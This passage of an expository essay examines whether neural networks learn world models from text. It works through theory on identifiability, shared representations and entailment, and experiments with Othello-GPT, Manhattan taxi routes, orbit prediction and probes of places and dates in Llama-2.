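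Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't limit how long convergence takes. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, proved a bound in 1978 for a learner that considers every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its data:

1. The learner gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length.
2. Suppose that the true source of the data is a program of K bits. The learner's prediction is a weighted mixture that includes this program with a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ.
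3. So the learner never gives any text less than 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability.
4. Its total penalty, in the sense of −log p, therefore exceeds the true source's penalty by at most K × ln 2, or about 0.69K, however long the text is.

The squared errors in the learner's probability for the next bit therefore have an expected sum of at most about 0.35K, where K is the number of bits needed to write down the true source. If K is 1,000, the expected number of times the learner's probability is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 35,000, even in an infinite text.

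This is the closest thing to a proof of Sutskever's argument from compression, since the learner does well because the source has a short description. But no computer can run Solomonoff's learner, which has to consider all programs, and a neural network is limited to the functions that its design and training can reach. The merging theorem also requires both forecasters to see the same data, so it gives no reason to expect a model trained on earth-centred almanacs to agree with one trained on sun-centred almanacs. And the "truth" that the predictions converge on is the process that produces the text, including any mistakes the writers share.

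Learners who come to agree about predictions may still disagree about causes. Suppose one learner begins 90 per cent sure that Kepler is right, and another begins 90 per cent sure that the earth is still and all the stars sway in step with the sun. The two theories assign the same probability to any given observation, so no observation changes the odds between them. After a million pages, the learners make identical predictions, but each is still 90 per cent sure of its original theory. This is consistent with the merging theorem, which is only about predictions.

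### Hidden causes that the data leave open

Statisticians call the hidden causes of some data identifiable if the distribution of the data fixes them, up to changes as harmless as renaming them or switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. In general, hidden causes are not identifiable. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, explain this with a result that goes back to work by Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen in 1999. They suppose that each observation x comes from hidden variables z through an unknown function, x = ψ(z), which may be as nonlinear as we like but loses no information. Then we can always construct rival hidden variables:

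1. Transform the true variables so that they become independent of one another and each follows the standard bell curve.
2. Rotate them by any angle. A cloud of points with this distribution is perfectly round, so it looks the same after the rotation.
3. Undo the transformation in step 1.

The new variables have the same distribution as the true ones, and an adjusted version of ψ produces the same data from them.

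For example, suppose that a town's weather depends on two independent quantities, temperature T and wind speed W, each measured from its average and scaled so that it follows the standard bell curve. Then A = (T + W)/√2 and B = (T − W)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve. They contain the same information as T and W, because T = (A + B)/√2 and W = (A − B)/√2. A network whose internal states tracked A and B could therefore predict every weather diary in town just as well as one whose states tracked T and W.

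A simple probe could still recover the temperature from this mixture by adding two numbers. But when the transformation in step 1 is complicated, the mixture can be so complex that no simple probe would recover anything. Putnam's permutation changed only what the words referred to, whereas here the structure inside the network may also differ.

### How simplicity can restore the hidden variables

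Zhang and colleagues point out that two solutions can fit the data equally well but be different functions, so a learner that prefers simple functions may favour one of them. They measure a function's simplicity by its degree. To define degree, they treat every variable as a string of bits with the values +1 and −1, much as computers store them. Any function of these bits can be written as a sum of products of bits, and its degree is the number of bits in the longest product.

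Suppose two facts about the weather are hidden. Let s be +1 when the sun is up and −1 when it is down, and let c be +1 when the sky is clear and −1 when it is cloudy. A rival representation keeps s but replaces c with m = s × c, which is +1 on clear days and cloudy nights and −1 otherwise. This loses no information, because c = s × m. But a question about cloud has degree 1 in s and c and degree 2 in s and m, while a question about m has degree 2 in s and c and degree 1 in s and m.

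Zhang and colleagues then assume a learner that solves all its tasks exactly while keeping the total degree of its functions as low as possible, and prove four results:

- With a single task, the learner gains nothing from forming a representation of the hidden variables, because solving the task directly never costs more.
- With many tasks, a shared representation can pay for itself, since the learner builds it once and each task may then become simpler.
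- If the tasks are a uniformly random sample of all possible functions, every representation that keeps the information costs the same on average. Whatever s and c make easier, s and m make harder.
- If the sample gives extra weight to tasks of low degree in the true variables, then as the number of tasks grows without limit, the cheapest representation consists of the true variables. Their order may change and some may have their signs flipped.

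The last result follows from breaking the tie in the third. Questions like "is it cloudy?" now come up more often than questions about m, so a representation that mixes the true variables makes the common questions harder to answer without making the rarer ones easy enough to compensate.

Next-token prediction plausibly counts as many tasks, because each context is a different prediction problem. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the right representation can matter on new cases even when it makes no difference in training. In one setting, the learner trains only on cases in which few of the hidden variables are −1, and is then tested on every combination. For some tasks, the simplest direct solution fits the training data perfectly but has a mean squared error above 1 on the new cases, which is worse than always answering zero. A solution built on the true variables also fits the training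 data perfectly, and it has no error on the new cases.

The theorem is a mathematical relative of Lewis's answer to Putnam, in which natural properties single out the right interpretation. In the theorem, they do so only if the learner's measure of simplicity suits the world. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network whose design favors functions that don't suit the world can learn the wrong variables. Their example is networks built from ReLU units, a standard component that produces functions made of straight pieces. These networks fit a curve like x³ within the range of their training data but not outside it. Replacing half of the units with ones that either pass on their input or square it greatly improved the results. The same change helped a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the flight and collision of objects with unfamiliar speeds and sizes.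 The experiments were small, but the transformers with and without the change both had almost no error in training, so the improvement didn't come from fitting the training data better.

Real text violates the assumption that observations lose no information about the hidden variables. A diary that records "a dull day" leaves out almost everything about the weather, and a preference for simplicity cannot restore all of it. The theorem also requires that the answer to at least some tasks be a hidden variable itself, though Zhang and colleagues suspect that this condition is often unnecessary.

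A subtler difficulty is that people's choices about what to write determine which tasks are common in a corpus. In the theorem, the sample at least slightly favours tasks that are simple in terms of the variables that generate the data. If gardeners constantly mention whether a plant is a weed and rarely mention its family, the common tasks will be simple in terms of "weed", and a preference for simplicity will favour that category. The learner would then have recovered hidden variables that did generate the text, but some of them would be the gardeners' classifications rather than botanical properties.

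### Why words and images could lead to the same table

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis also relies on simplicity and on the pressure of many tasks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that networks prefer simple solutions. They also offer a mathematical argument about what networks might converge on, for an idealised world:

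1. The world is a sequence of separate events. Each modality, such as images or words, records every event by a fixed one-to-one code, so different events always get different records.
2. A contrastive learner sees pairs of records. Some pairs come from events close together in time, and the rest are independent draws. The learner has to tell which kind of pair it is looking at.
3. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a and b form a nearby pair, and P(a) and P(b) their separate probabilities. The best possible estimate of the log odds that a and b are a nearby pair is log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] plus a constant. The main term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is positive if a and b occur together more often than chance would produce, and negative if they do so less often.
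4. The learner turns each record into a vector and estimates the log odds with an inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. At its best, the inner products equal the PMI values plus a constant.
5. A one-to-one code changes the name of an event but not its probability. So P(a, b) is the same for images, words and the events themselves, and learners in every modality arrive at the same table of PMI values, which Huh and colleagues call a kernel.

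We can work this out for a world with only three events: a red flash, an orange flash and a blue flash, each with probability 1/3. If two flashes occurred independently, any given ordered pair would have probability 1/9, or about 0.111.

| Pair | Probability, in the order given | Ratio to chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, orange | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.59 |
| red, blue | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.80 |
| orange, blue | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.80 |
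| red, red | 0.083 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| orange, orange | 0.083 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| blue, blue | 0.233 | 2.10 | 0.74 |

A camera might record the flashes as three pixel codes, and a writer might record them as "red", "orange" and "blue". Both records produce this table. A learner that had never seen a colour would know from the words alone that red and orange tend to occur together and that blue tends to occur apart from them.

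Swapping the words "red" and "orange" throughout the text leaves its statistics unchanged, because the two have identical relations to everything else. Someone who compared the writer's table with the camera's could therefore work out which pixel code is "blue" but not which is "red". In a richer world, fewer colours would be interchangeable in this way. This is presumably why the program described by Ramidi and Scharp could match words with images by their similarities once it knew a few pairs.

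If a language has a single word for red and orange, its table has only two entries in each row. The PMI of that word with "blue" is still −0.80, but nothing in the table shows that the word covers two colours. The code is no longer one-to-one, so the distinction between red and orange is lost. Huh and colleagues accept that their argument holds strictly only for one-to-one codes. They ask whether language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They conjecture, but do not prove, that when codes lose information, two representations will match only up to a limit set by the information the modalities share and the capacity of the models.

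The colour table also shows that step 4 needs a condition. Red occurs with orange more often than with itself, and no vectors can have these values as inner products, whatever constant we add. The squared distance between the vectors for red and orange would have to be −0.29 − 0.29 − 2 × 0.59, or about −1.76, and a squared distance can't be negative. Huh and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that events vary smoothly enough, which in particular requires each event to occur near itself often enough. They think convergence probably doesn't require the inner products to match the table exactly. In the three-colour world, learners from both modalities would at least still be trained to approximate the same table.

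Even if every condition holds, the shared table is a limited model of reality because it contains only facts about pairs and ignores their order in time. If the history of the world ran backwards, so that thunder came before lightning, every PMI value would stay the same. A world model also has to track how states change. Language models do learn from word order, but that means they are not the learners the proof describes.

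Step 1 also assumes that each modality records every event, but writers choose what to mention. If people remark on green bananas and take yellow ones for granted, "banana" may appear with "green" in text more often than bananas appear green in photographs. A text model and an image model could then each learn its own table perfectly and still disagree. How similar the representations of real models are is an empirical question.

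### What text reveals about the meanings of sentences

The three-colour argument treats words as labels for events. Sentences also have logical relations to one another, and William Merrill and several colleagues have studied whether a learner could recover those relations from text alone. They started from a version of Bender and Koller's octopus in which the learner reads computer code but never sees a program run. Critics replied that code often contains evidence of what it does, because programmers write tests such as "assert x == 3" and usually write tests that pass.

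*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) studies a learning algorithm that gets more help than any text could give. The algorithm can check, always correctly, whether any two expressions have the same value in any context it chooses. After a finite number of checks, it must turn each expression into a representation, so that comparing two representations shows whether the expressions are equal in any given context.

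This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, and uses that string's position as the representation. "2+6" and "8" then get the same number, because the search stops at the same string for both.

Learning which expressions have the same value can be impossible if values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small programs in which a symbol M stands for a secret number, possibly infinity. One expression checks whether n is less than M, where n varies from program to program. The learner has to decide when this expression equals "True". Suppose that M is infinite and the learner has queried various values of n up to 1,000, receiving "yes" each time. It would have received the same answers if M were 1,001,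 so it must form the same representations in both cases, and it will be wrong about some larger n in one of them.

The proof is sound, but a person who didn't know M and could ask only a finite number of questions would fail in the same way. As Merrill and colleagues note, the difficulty also largely disappears if we limit the size of n, because the learner can then find M by repeatedly halving the range. They require the learner to make no errors. They say they prove nothing about natural languages, but they expect those to be harder if anything, since the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on circumstances outside the text.

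Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) later reached a more positive result in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* by making assumptions about writers. The paper starts with writers who choose at random, with equal probability, among all the sentences they believe. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For these writers, x entails y exactly when the text "x, y" is as probable as the text "x, x".

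A world with two equally likely situations shows why. John has either one cat or two, and the only sentences are "John has at least one cat" and "John has at least two cats". Every text consists of two sentences. If John has one cat, the speaker can only say "at least one" twice. If he has two, all four texts are equally likely, so each has an overall probability of 1/8, and "at least one, at least one" gets a further 1/2 from the other situation. Now compare:

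- "At least two, at least one" has a probability of 1/8, and so does "at least two, at least two". The test correctly finds that having at least two cats entails having at least one.
- "At least one, at least two" has a probability of 1/8, but "at least one, at least one" has a probability of 5/8. The test correctly finds no entailment in this direction.

Nobody talks like this, so Merrill and colleagues also considered Gricean speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who weigh how much a sentence would tell the listener against the effort of saying it. If x entails y, then after x the sentence y tells the listener nothing new, so only the effort of saying y affects the speaker's choice between saying it and stopping. The same is true after the speaker has said y. So x entails y exactly when the probability of "x, y" divided by that of "x" followed by the end of the text equals the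 probability of "y, y" divided by that of "y" followed by the end of the text.

This requires knowing the true probability of each text, and texts like "y, y" are very rare. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. For ten-word sentences, it would take about 10¹⁷, or ten million such corpora. A language model might do better by generalising to unseen texts, but its training does little to make its probabilities accurate for such rare texts. In an artificial language with three possible situations and seven utterances, a simple model, which predicted each word from the two before it, separated entailment from non-entailment better than raw counts did.

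Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried a similar test on real language models and natural sentences. It detected entailment well above chance on many datasets, but scores that the theory treats as evidence for entailment turned out to be evidence against it. They traced the failure to the assumption that speakers avoid redundancy. People often restate and summarise, so a sentence entailed by the previous one can be more likely for that reason. The experiment supports the general idea that text statistics reflect meaning, but it also shows that a proof can mislead badly when its assumptions about speakers are wrong.

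Even an ideal version of the test would reveal little about which world we live in, because the speakers in these theorems say what they believe, whether or not it is true. If a community believed that John has two cats when he has none, its members would still use "at least one" and "at least two" with the same logical relation between them. A learner could recover that relation perfectly and still be wrong about how many cats John has.

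### What a single utterance leaves out

Much of what people mean depends on things they don't say. Mandarin speakers can drop a pronoun, so a question that literally reads "have chewing gum?" may mean "do you have chewing gum?" A reader who sees only the sentence may not know who "you" is, though someone who has just had dinner with the speaker does.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, turn this into a limit on any system that sees only the utterance. They treat the speaker's intended meaning M, the utterance U and the context C as random variables, and measure uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The uncertainty that remains about the meaning once we have the utterance has two parts:

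H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is irreducible, since it remains even for a listener who knows the context. I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that the utterance leaves but the context would resolve. Cheng and Cotterell assume that people usually understand each other, so that context would resolve most of the uncertainty in a bare utterance.

They use Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to get from uncertainty to a limit on accuracy. Suppose there are eight possible meanings, and a system guesses one with an error rate of e. We could remove the remaining uncertainty in two steps. First, we learn whether the guess was right, which gives us at most H₂(e) bits, the uncertainty about a coin that lands heads with probability e. If the guess was wrong, we then learn which of the other seven meanings was right, which gives us at most log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits.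 We need the second step only with probability e, so the remaining uncertainty can't exceed H₂(e) + 2.81e bits.

If the utterance leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, the error rate e must be at least about 0.37, because 0.95 + 2.81 × 0.37 is roughly 2. No system can be right more than about 63 per cent of the time. If the utterance leaves only half a bit, the limit rises to about 94 per cent. More training data can't raise either limit, because the uncertainty comes from the utterance and not from the learner.

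Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on about 905,000 lines of Mandarin television subtitles. Each line had exactly one intended pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20 per cent of cases. They fed a sample of 50,000 lines to six models, three of which had also been trained on images, and trained probes to identify the intended pronoun from each model's internal states. They calculated a maximum accuracy of about 94 per cent. A simple rule that copies a spoken pronoun and guesses "I" for a dropped one was right 85 per cent of the time, and none of the models did much better.

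They appear to have calculated this ceiling from the pronoun alone, counting a dropped pronoun as one more form. The other words in a sentence can also provide clues, so the real ceiling may be higher. The more telling result is that models trained on enormous amounts of text could find few such clues.

The second test used a game in which a speaker sees three patches of colour and describes one, for instance as "darkish red", so that a partner can pick it out. Using data from about 39,000 successful rounds, the models had to estimate the exact colour from the description alone. Cheng and Cotterell calculated that no system could come within a distance of 0.2 of the correct colour, on scales from 0 to 1, more than 70 per cent of the time. All six models had success rates below that limit.

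This test needed a version of the theorem for continuous meanings, and the proof of that version has a gap. It divides the space of meanings among landmarks and assumes that a guess close enough to the true meaning has the same nearest landmark, which is false near a boundary. Suppose meanings are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 4, with landmarks at 0, 2 and 4, and the utterance reveals only whether the meaning is in the lower or the upper half. Guessing 1 for the lower half and 3 for the upper always comes within a distance of 1, yet the formula puts the ceiling on the success rate at about 77 per cent. The colour result is therefore a measurement of six models, and its 70 per cent isn't a proven limit. The version for a finite set of meanings doesn't have this gap.

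The finite version is a real limit, but it also applies to people. Anyone who reads a subtitle without seeing the programme has to guess the missing pronoun. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, and language models often receive it, which leaves them less to guess.

Most importantly, their theorem limits how well a system can recover what one speaker meant by one utterance, not what it can learn about the world from a corpus. From a diary entry that reads "colder than yesterday", a system can't tell which town the writer meant, what the temperature was or even whether she was describing the weather. But from thousands of entries by different people and a physics book, it could still work out the temperature at which ponds freeze.

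## Experiments in small worlds whose true state is known

Researchers have trained networks on records of small worlds, such as a board game or the streets of Manhattan. A short program can calculate the true state of such a world after every step, but nobody has a complete record of the true state of the wider world.

### A network trained on lists of Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so working out the colour of a single disc can require the whole history of the game.

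Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in games of Othello. It received each game as a list of tokens such as "C5", each naming one of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. Nothing in the lists showed that C5 is next to C4, or that the game has a board, two players and discs of two colours. They trained one version on 20 million random legal games and another on about 112,000 championship games.

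On new games, the version trained on random games predicted an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and trained a new network on the rest. Its error rate on unseen games was still 0.02 per cent.

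They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the network's best layer, a two-layer probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified at least 25 per cent on an untrained network. This helps answer Newman's objection, since a probe that could construct the board by itself would have succeeded with both networks. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted entries of a vector, misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares.

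Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. When they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, a linear probe was right about up to 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with about 75 per cent when the labels were "black" and "white". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such a probe works even on a single-layer network.

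"Mine" combines two facts, the disc's colour and whose turn it is, much as the variable m in the weather example combined sun and cloud. That mixture made the common questions harder, but this one makes them easier because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". The network represents the board from a player's point of view, but this is only a difference of notation, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other.

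### What an intervention adds to a probe

A successful probe shows that a network's internal states contain some information, but the network may not use it. Suppose a network predicts sunset times and tracks the day of the year. A probe could estimate the temperature from the network's internal states fairly well, because July is warmer than January, even though the network doesn't use temperature in its predictions.

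To find out whether Othello-GPT uses the board, Li and colleagues altered the board inside it:

1. They gave the network the first part of a game and used the probe to read the board from its activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to a prediction.
2. They chose one disc and adjusted the activations until the probe reported the opposite colour.
3. They let the network finish its calculation from the adjusted activations.
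4. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's N most probable moves. Every missing move and every illegal one counted as an error.

Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. In another 1,000 cases, where legal play could never produce the altered board, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. These impossible boards provide the best evidence because they can't have appeared in training, so the network can't have memorized which moves follow them.

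Nanda and colleagues did the same more simply, by adding the probe's vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. This resulted in an average of 0.10 errors. They could also erase a disc by adding the vector for "empty".

An intervention can show that a representation affects the output, but not whether the network can also reach its answers in other ways. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the network first had the whole board right with the layer at which it first had the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the moves right before the board, and this became more common towards the end. Altering the network's representation of the board in late positions still changed the moves accordingly, with 0.112 errors on average. They suggested that the network contains several mechanisms, some of which need only part of the board. Late in the game,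 an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may only need to check that the square is empty and what surrounds it.

### Othello with larger models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven models, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent.

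Earlier training on ordinary text gave most of the models no advantage, and it often made them worse when they had few games to learn from. After 2,000 random games, GPT-2 had an error rate of 49.2 per cent if it started from scratch and 74.4 per cent if it had already been trained on text. Mistral was an exception. The experiments are therefore evidence of what this type of network can learn from game records, but much weaker evidence of what it has learned from books.

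Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' representations and found them very similar. They report matching representations with up to 99 per cent accuracy without any paired examples, and present this as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's claims about learning from form alone.

The symmetry of the board limits what such a match can establish. Othello's starting position looks the same if we turn the board through 180 degrees or reflect it in either long diagonal. If we rename the squares accordingly, the random games keep the same probabilities, so no learner could tell from the games alone which of the four arrangements the players are using. This is a small version of Putnam's permutation argument, and someone could resolve the ambiguity by pointing to one square and calling it C5.

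### Directions that imply an impossible map

A high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a model tracks the state of the game. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Any column that isn't full is legal. A model that always assigns each column a probability of one seventh will choose legally in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it has no information about the board.

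They therefore looked at longer continuations and devised two tests:

- **Compression:** if two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction:** if two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow the continuations that are possible in one state but not in the other.

The main experiment used real pick-up and drop-off points of Manhattan taxis, on a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. One network learned from the shortest routes. A second learned from routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, as they effectively do in traffic. A third learned from random walks.

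| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Compression (precision) | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest in traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

To create detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's turn with another legal one, as if a street were closed. When one turn in ten was replaced, the networks trained on shortest routes almost never reached the destination by a valid route. For the network trained on random walks, 74 per cent of routes were valid even when three quarters of its turns were replaced at random.

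Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own mistakes. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so random slips alone didn't explain the flaws in the network's map.

These results show that a variable can be readable from a network without governing its behaviour. A probe could find the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time, yet the networks often allowed different continuations for two routes that ended at the same intersection.

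The tests are a little too strict for the networks trained on shortest routes. They count a continuation as allowed only if the network gives each turn a probability above 1 per cent, and a network trained only on shortest routes can reasonably give a legal but roundabout turn less than that. This could explain some of the low scores for distinction, but not the failures of compression, because the shortest way from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi reached the intersection.

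The choice of training routes mattered. The random-walk network had the most data, but quantity is probably not the main reason it succeeded, since the second network had about ten times as many routes as the first and did no better with detours. In Othello, the network trained on random games passed both tests, and the one trained on championship games did badly. But there were also far more random games, so we can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

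### Predicting orbits without finding the law of force

Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses. Newton later explained them by a force that grows with the masses of the sun and the planet and falls with the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also find this law.

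Researchers trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it briefly to report forces, using the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system. If the transformer had already been calculating something like force, it should have needed only a few examples, but its answers for the remaining points were poor.

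In a larger test, the researchers asked the model for the strength of the force in many solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

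That comparison wasn't entirely fair. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its mass makes almost no difference to its orbit, so a network that sees only positions has little chance of inferring it. The researchers reduced the problem by revealing the force at two points of every test orbit, but the simple method received the masses directly. The test on our own solar system is more convincing, because the researchers scaled the forces in each orbit so that the masses didn't matter.

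They also gave positions from five solar systems to three language models of the time (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each system, the models received the force at 10 of 450 points, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. These models had learned from a great deal of text about physics, so evidently a model can be able to state a law and still not recognise it in unlabelled numbers. But the test was small, and developers have since released much stronger models.

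Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of the original failure on how the data were encoded. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network began with no information about which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined its token vectors and found that a linear probe could recover positions with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly can't accurately calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

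They trained new networks that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. What these networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they could see:

- With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9).
- With two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

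Limiting a network to a few past positions favours learning the force. If the time step is small, the next position is roughly twice the current position, minus the previous one, plus the acceleration times the square of the time step. A network that sees only two positions can therefore predict the third by computing the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that sees many positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

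This weakens the claim that transformers can't find Newton's law, but it supports the worry about underdetermination. The orbits fit both descriptions, and the network's design determined which one it learned. Accuracy wasn't a reason to prefer Newton's law either, since the networks that were given more positions made better predictions. The researchers chose to give the network two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law.

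Liu and colleagues also used a simpler world, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. Their evidence comes from probes. They speculate that a network that represents forces will do better in unfamiliar situations.

### One coherent state or many local rules

Researchers disagree about how to describe what these networks have learned. One view is that Othello-GPT keeps a representation of the board and uses it to choose a move. The other is that it has many separate rules that each work in certain situations and together produce legal moves most of the time. Vafa and colleagues favour the second view, and cite a 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong that describes Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics".

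In one experiment, they took networks trained on Othello moves and trained them further to report the whole board. Even when the reported board was wrong, it often allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The networks seemed to recover only as much of the board as they needed for the next move.

In another experiment, the researchers assigned a 0 or a 1 to each board at random and trained networks on 100 examples to test whether a network would give the same answer for two orders of play that lead to the same board. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70, compared with 0.71 for one that had not. Learning Othello raised the scores of four other types of network, but it made all five types worse at telling different boards apart.

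But random labels are unrelated to the game, and the same paper reports more favourable results for meaningful questions. The transformer correctly identified whether black or white had more discs 96 per cent of the time if it had learned Othello and 75 per cent if it hadn't. A gain this large would be very unlikely if the network had no useful information about the board.

The two views are also more compatible than they sound, because a network could use separate local rules to work out each square and still combine the results into a board that guides its moves. Structural correspondence depends on whether the rules remain consistent with one another in unfamiliar cases. Othello-GPT's rules did so even on impossible boards, while those of the taxi networks trained on shortest routes became inconsistent after a few detours.

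### Places and dates in models of ordinary text

We can similarly check models trained on human writing against known latitudes and dates. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the Llama-2 models the names of about 40,000 places, such as "Caspian Sea", and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They did the same for places in the United States and New York, and for dates.

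In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes reached an R² of 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York. They reached 0.84 for the years historical figures died and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books. Smaller models generally did worse.

Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. If a model recorded only which country each place is in, a probe could learn the average latitude of each country and produce a fairly accurate map, even though the model contained no geometry.

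To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out of training. The probe tended to put missing countries in the right direction but not the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, and conceded that it might instead have a hierarchy of regional labels.

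The evidence for dates is stronger. Leaving out a whole century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. For New York, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not much better than guessing.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applies a more flexible probe to these data, using the smallest Llama-2 model. The probe searches for smooth functions of the date that the activations express well, rather than a single direction that increases with the date, and traces the curve these functions form. The researchers kept half of the places and works for testing. The method gives a fuller picture of how a model arranges dates, but it can't show that the model uses this information. That requires an intervention, and Gurnee and Tegmark report only basic ones, on individual neurons.

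The map also reflects who wrote the text. Gurnee and Tegmark say the results for New York were poor because most places on that list are obscure, and they had already removed places with few Wikipedia readers from the world list. A model may represent a famous lake's location accurately and a little-known school's hardly at all, even though both have definite locations.

### From game records to human writing

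A list of Othello moves is complete, in that anyone who knows the rules can work out the board from it. It is also accurate and has no point of view, since two careful scorers would write the same list whichever player they supported. Ordinary text has none of these properties, so the theorem about recovering hidden variables fits game records much better.

Othello-GPT was trained only to predict symbols, yet it formed a representation of the board, which was never described in its training data, and used that representation to choose moves. This refutes the argument, sometimes made, that a system trained this way can learn only which symbols tend to follow which. Some human writing, such as recipes, directions and reports of chess matches, resembles a game record closely enough for the same thing to happen.

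The taxi networks had accurate data about an unchanging city and made near-perfect predictions, but their maps of the city were incoherent. Fluent and mostly correct text is therefore poor evidence that a language model has a coherent picture of its subject. Language models are probably more like the networks trained on shortest routes, because human text is also a selective record.

Language models do have one advantage over the taxi networks, which never saw a map. Human writing includes atlases, rule books and physics textbooks that describe the structure of their subjects directly, so a model can use general statements to organise particular reports.

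Unlike these records, human writing also contains false reports. If some scorers wrote down the wrong squares, a network would have to learn their habits as well as the game, as with the weather diaries.

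## Experiments with text that errs, disagrees or stops at a date

Suppose three people record the same Othello game and each writes down a few wrong squares. Comparing the records can correct most of the mistakes if each person made different ones, but it doesn't help if two of them copied from the third. Pretraining also gives a language model many records of the same things, so the model could end up more accurate than any of its sources. Whether it does depends on how the sources' mistakes are related and on how we choose an answer from the model's probabilities.

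### How a mixture of authors becomes a vote

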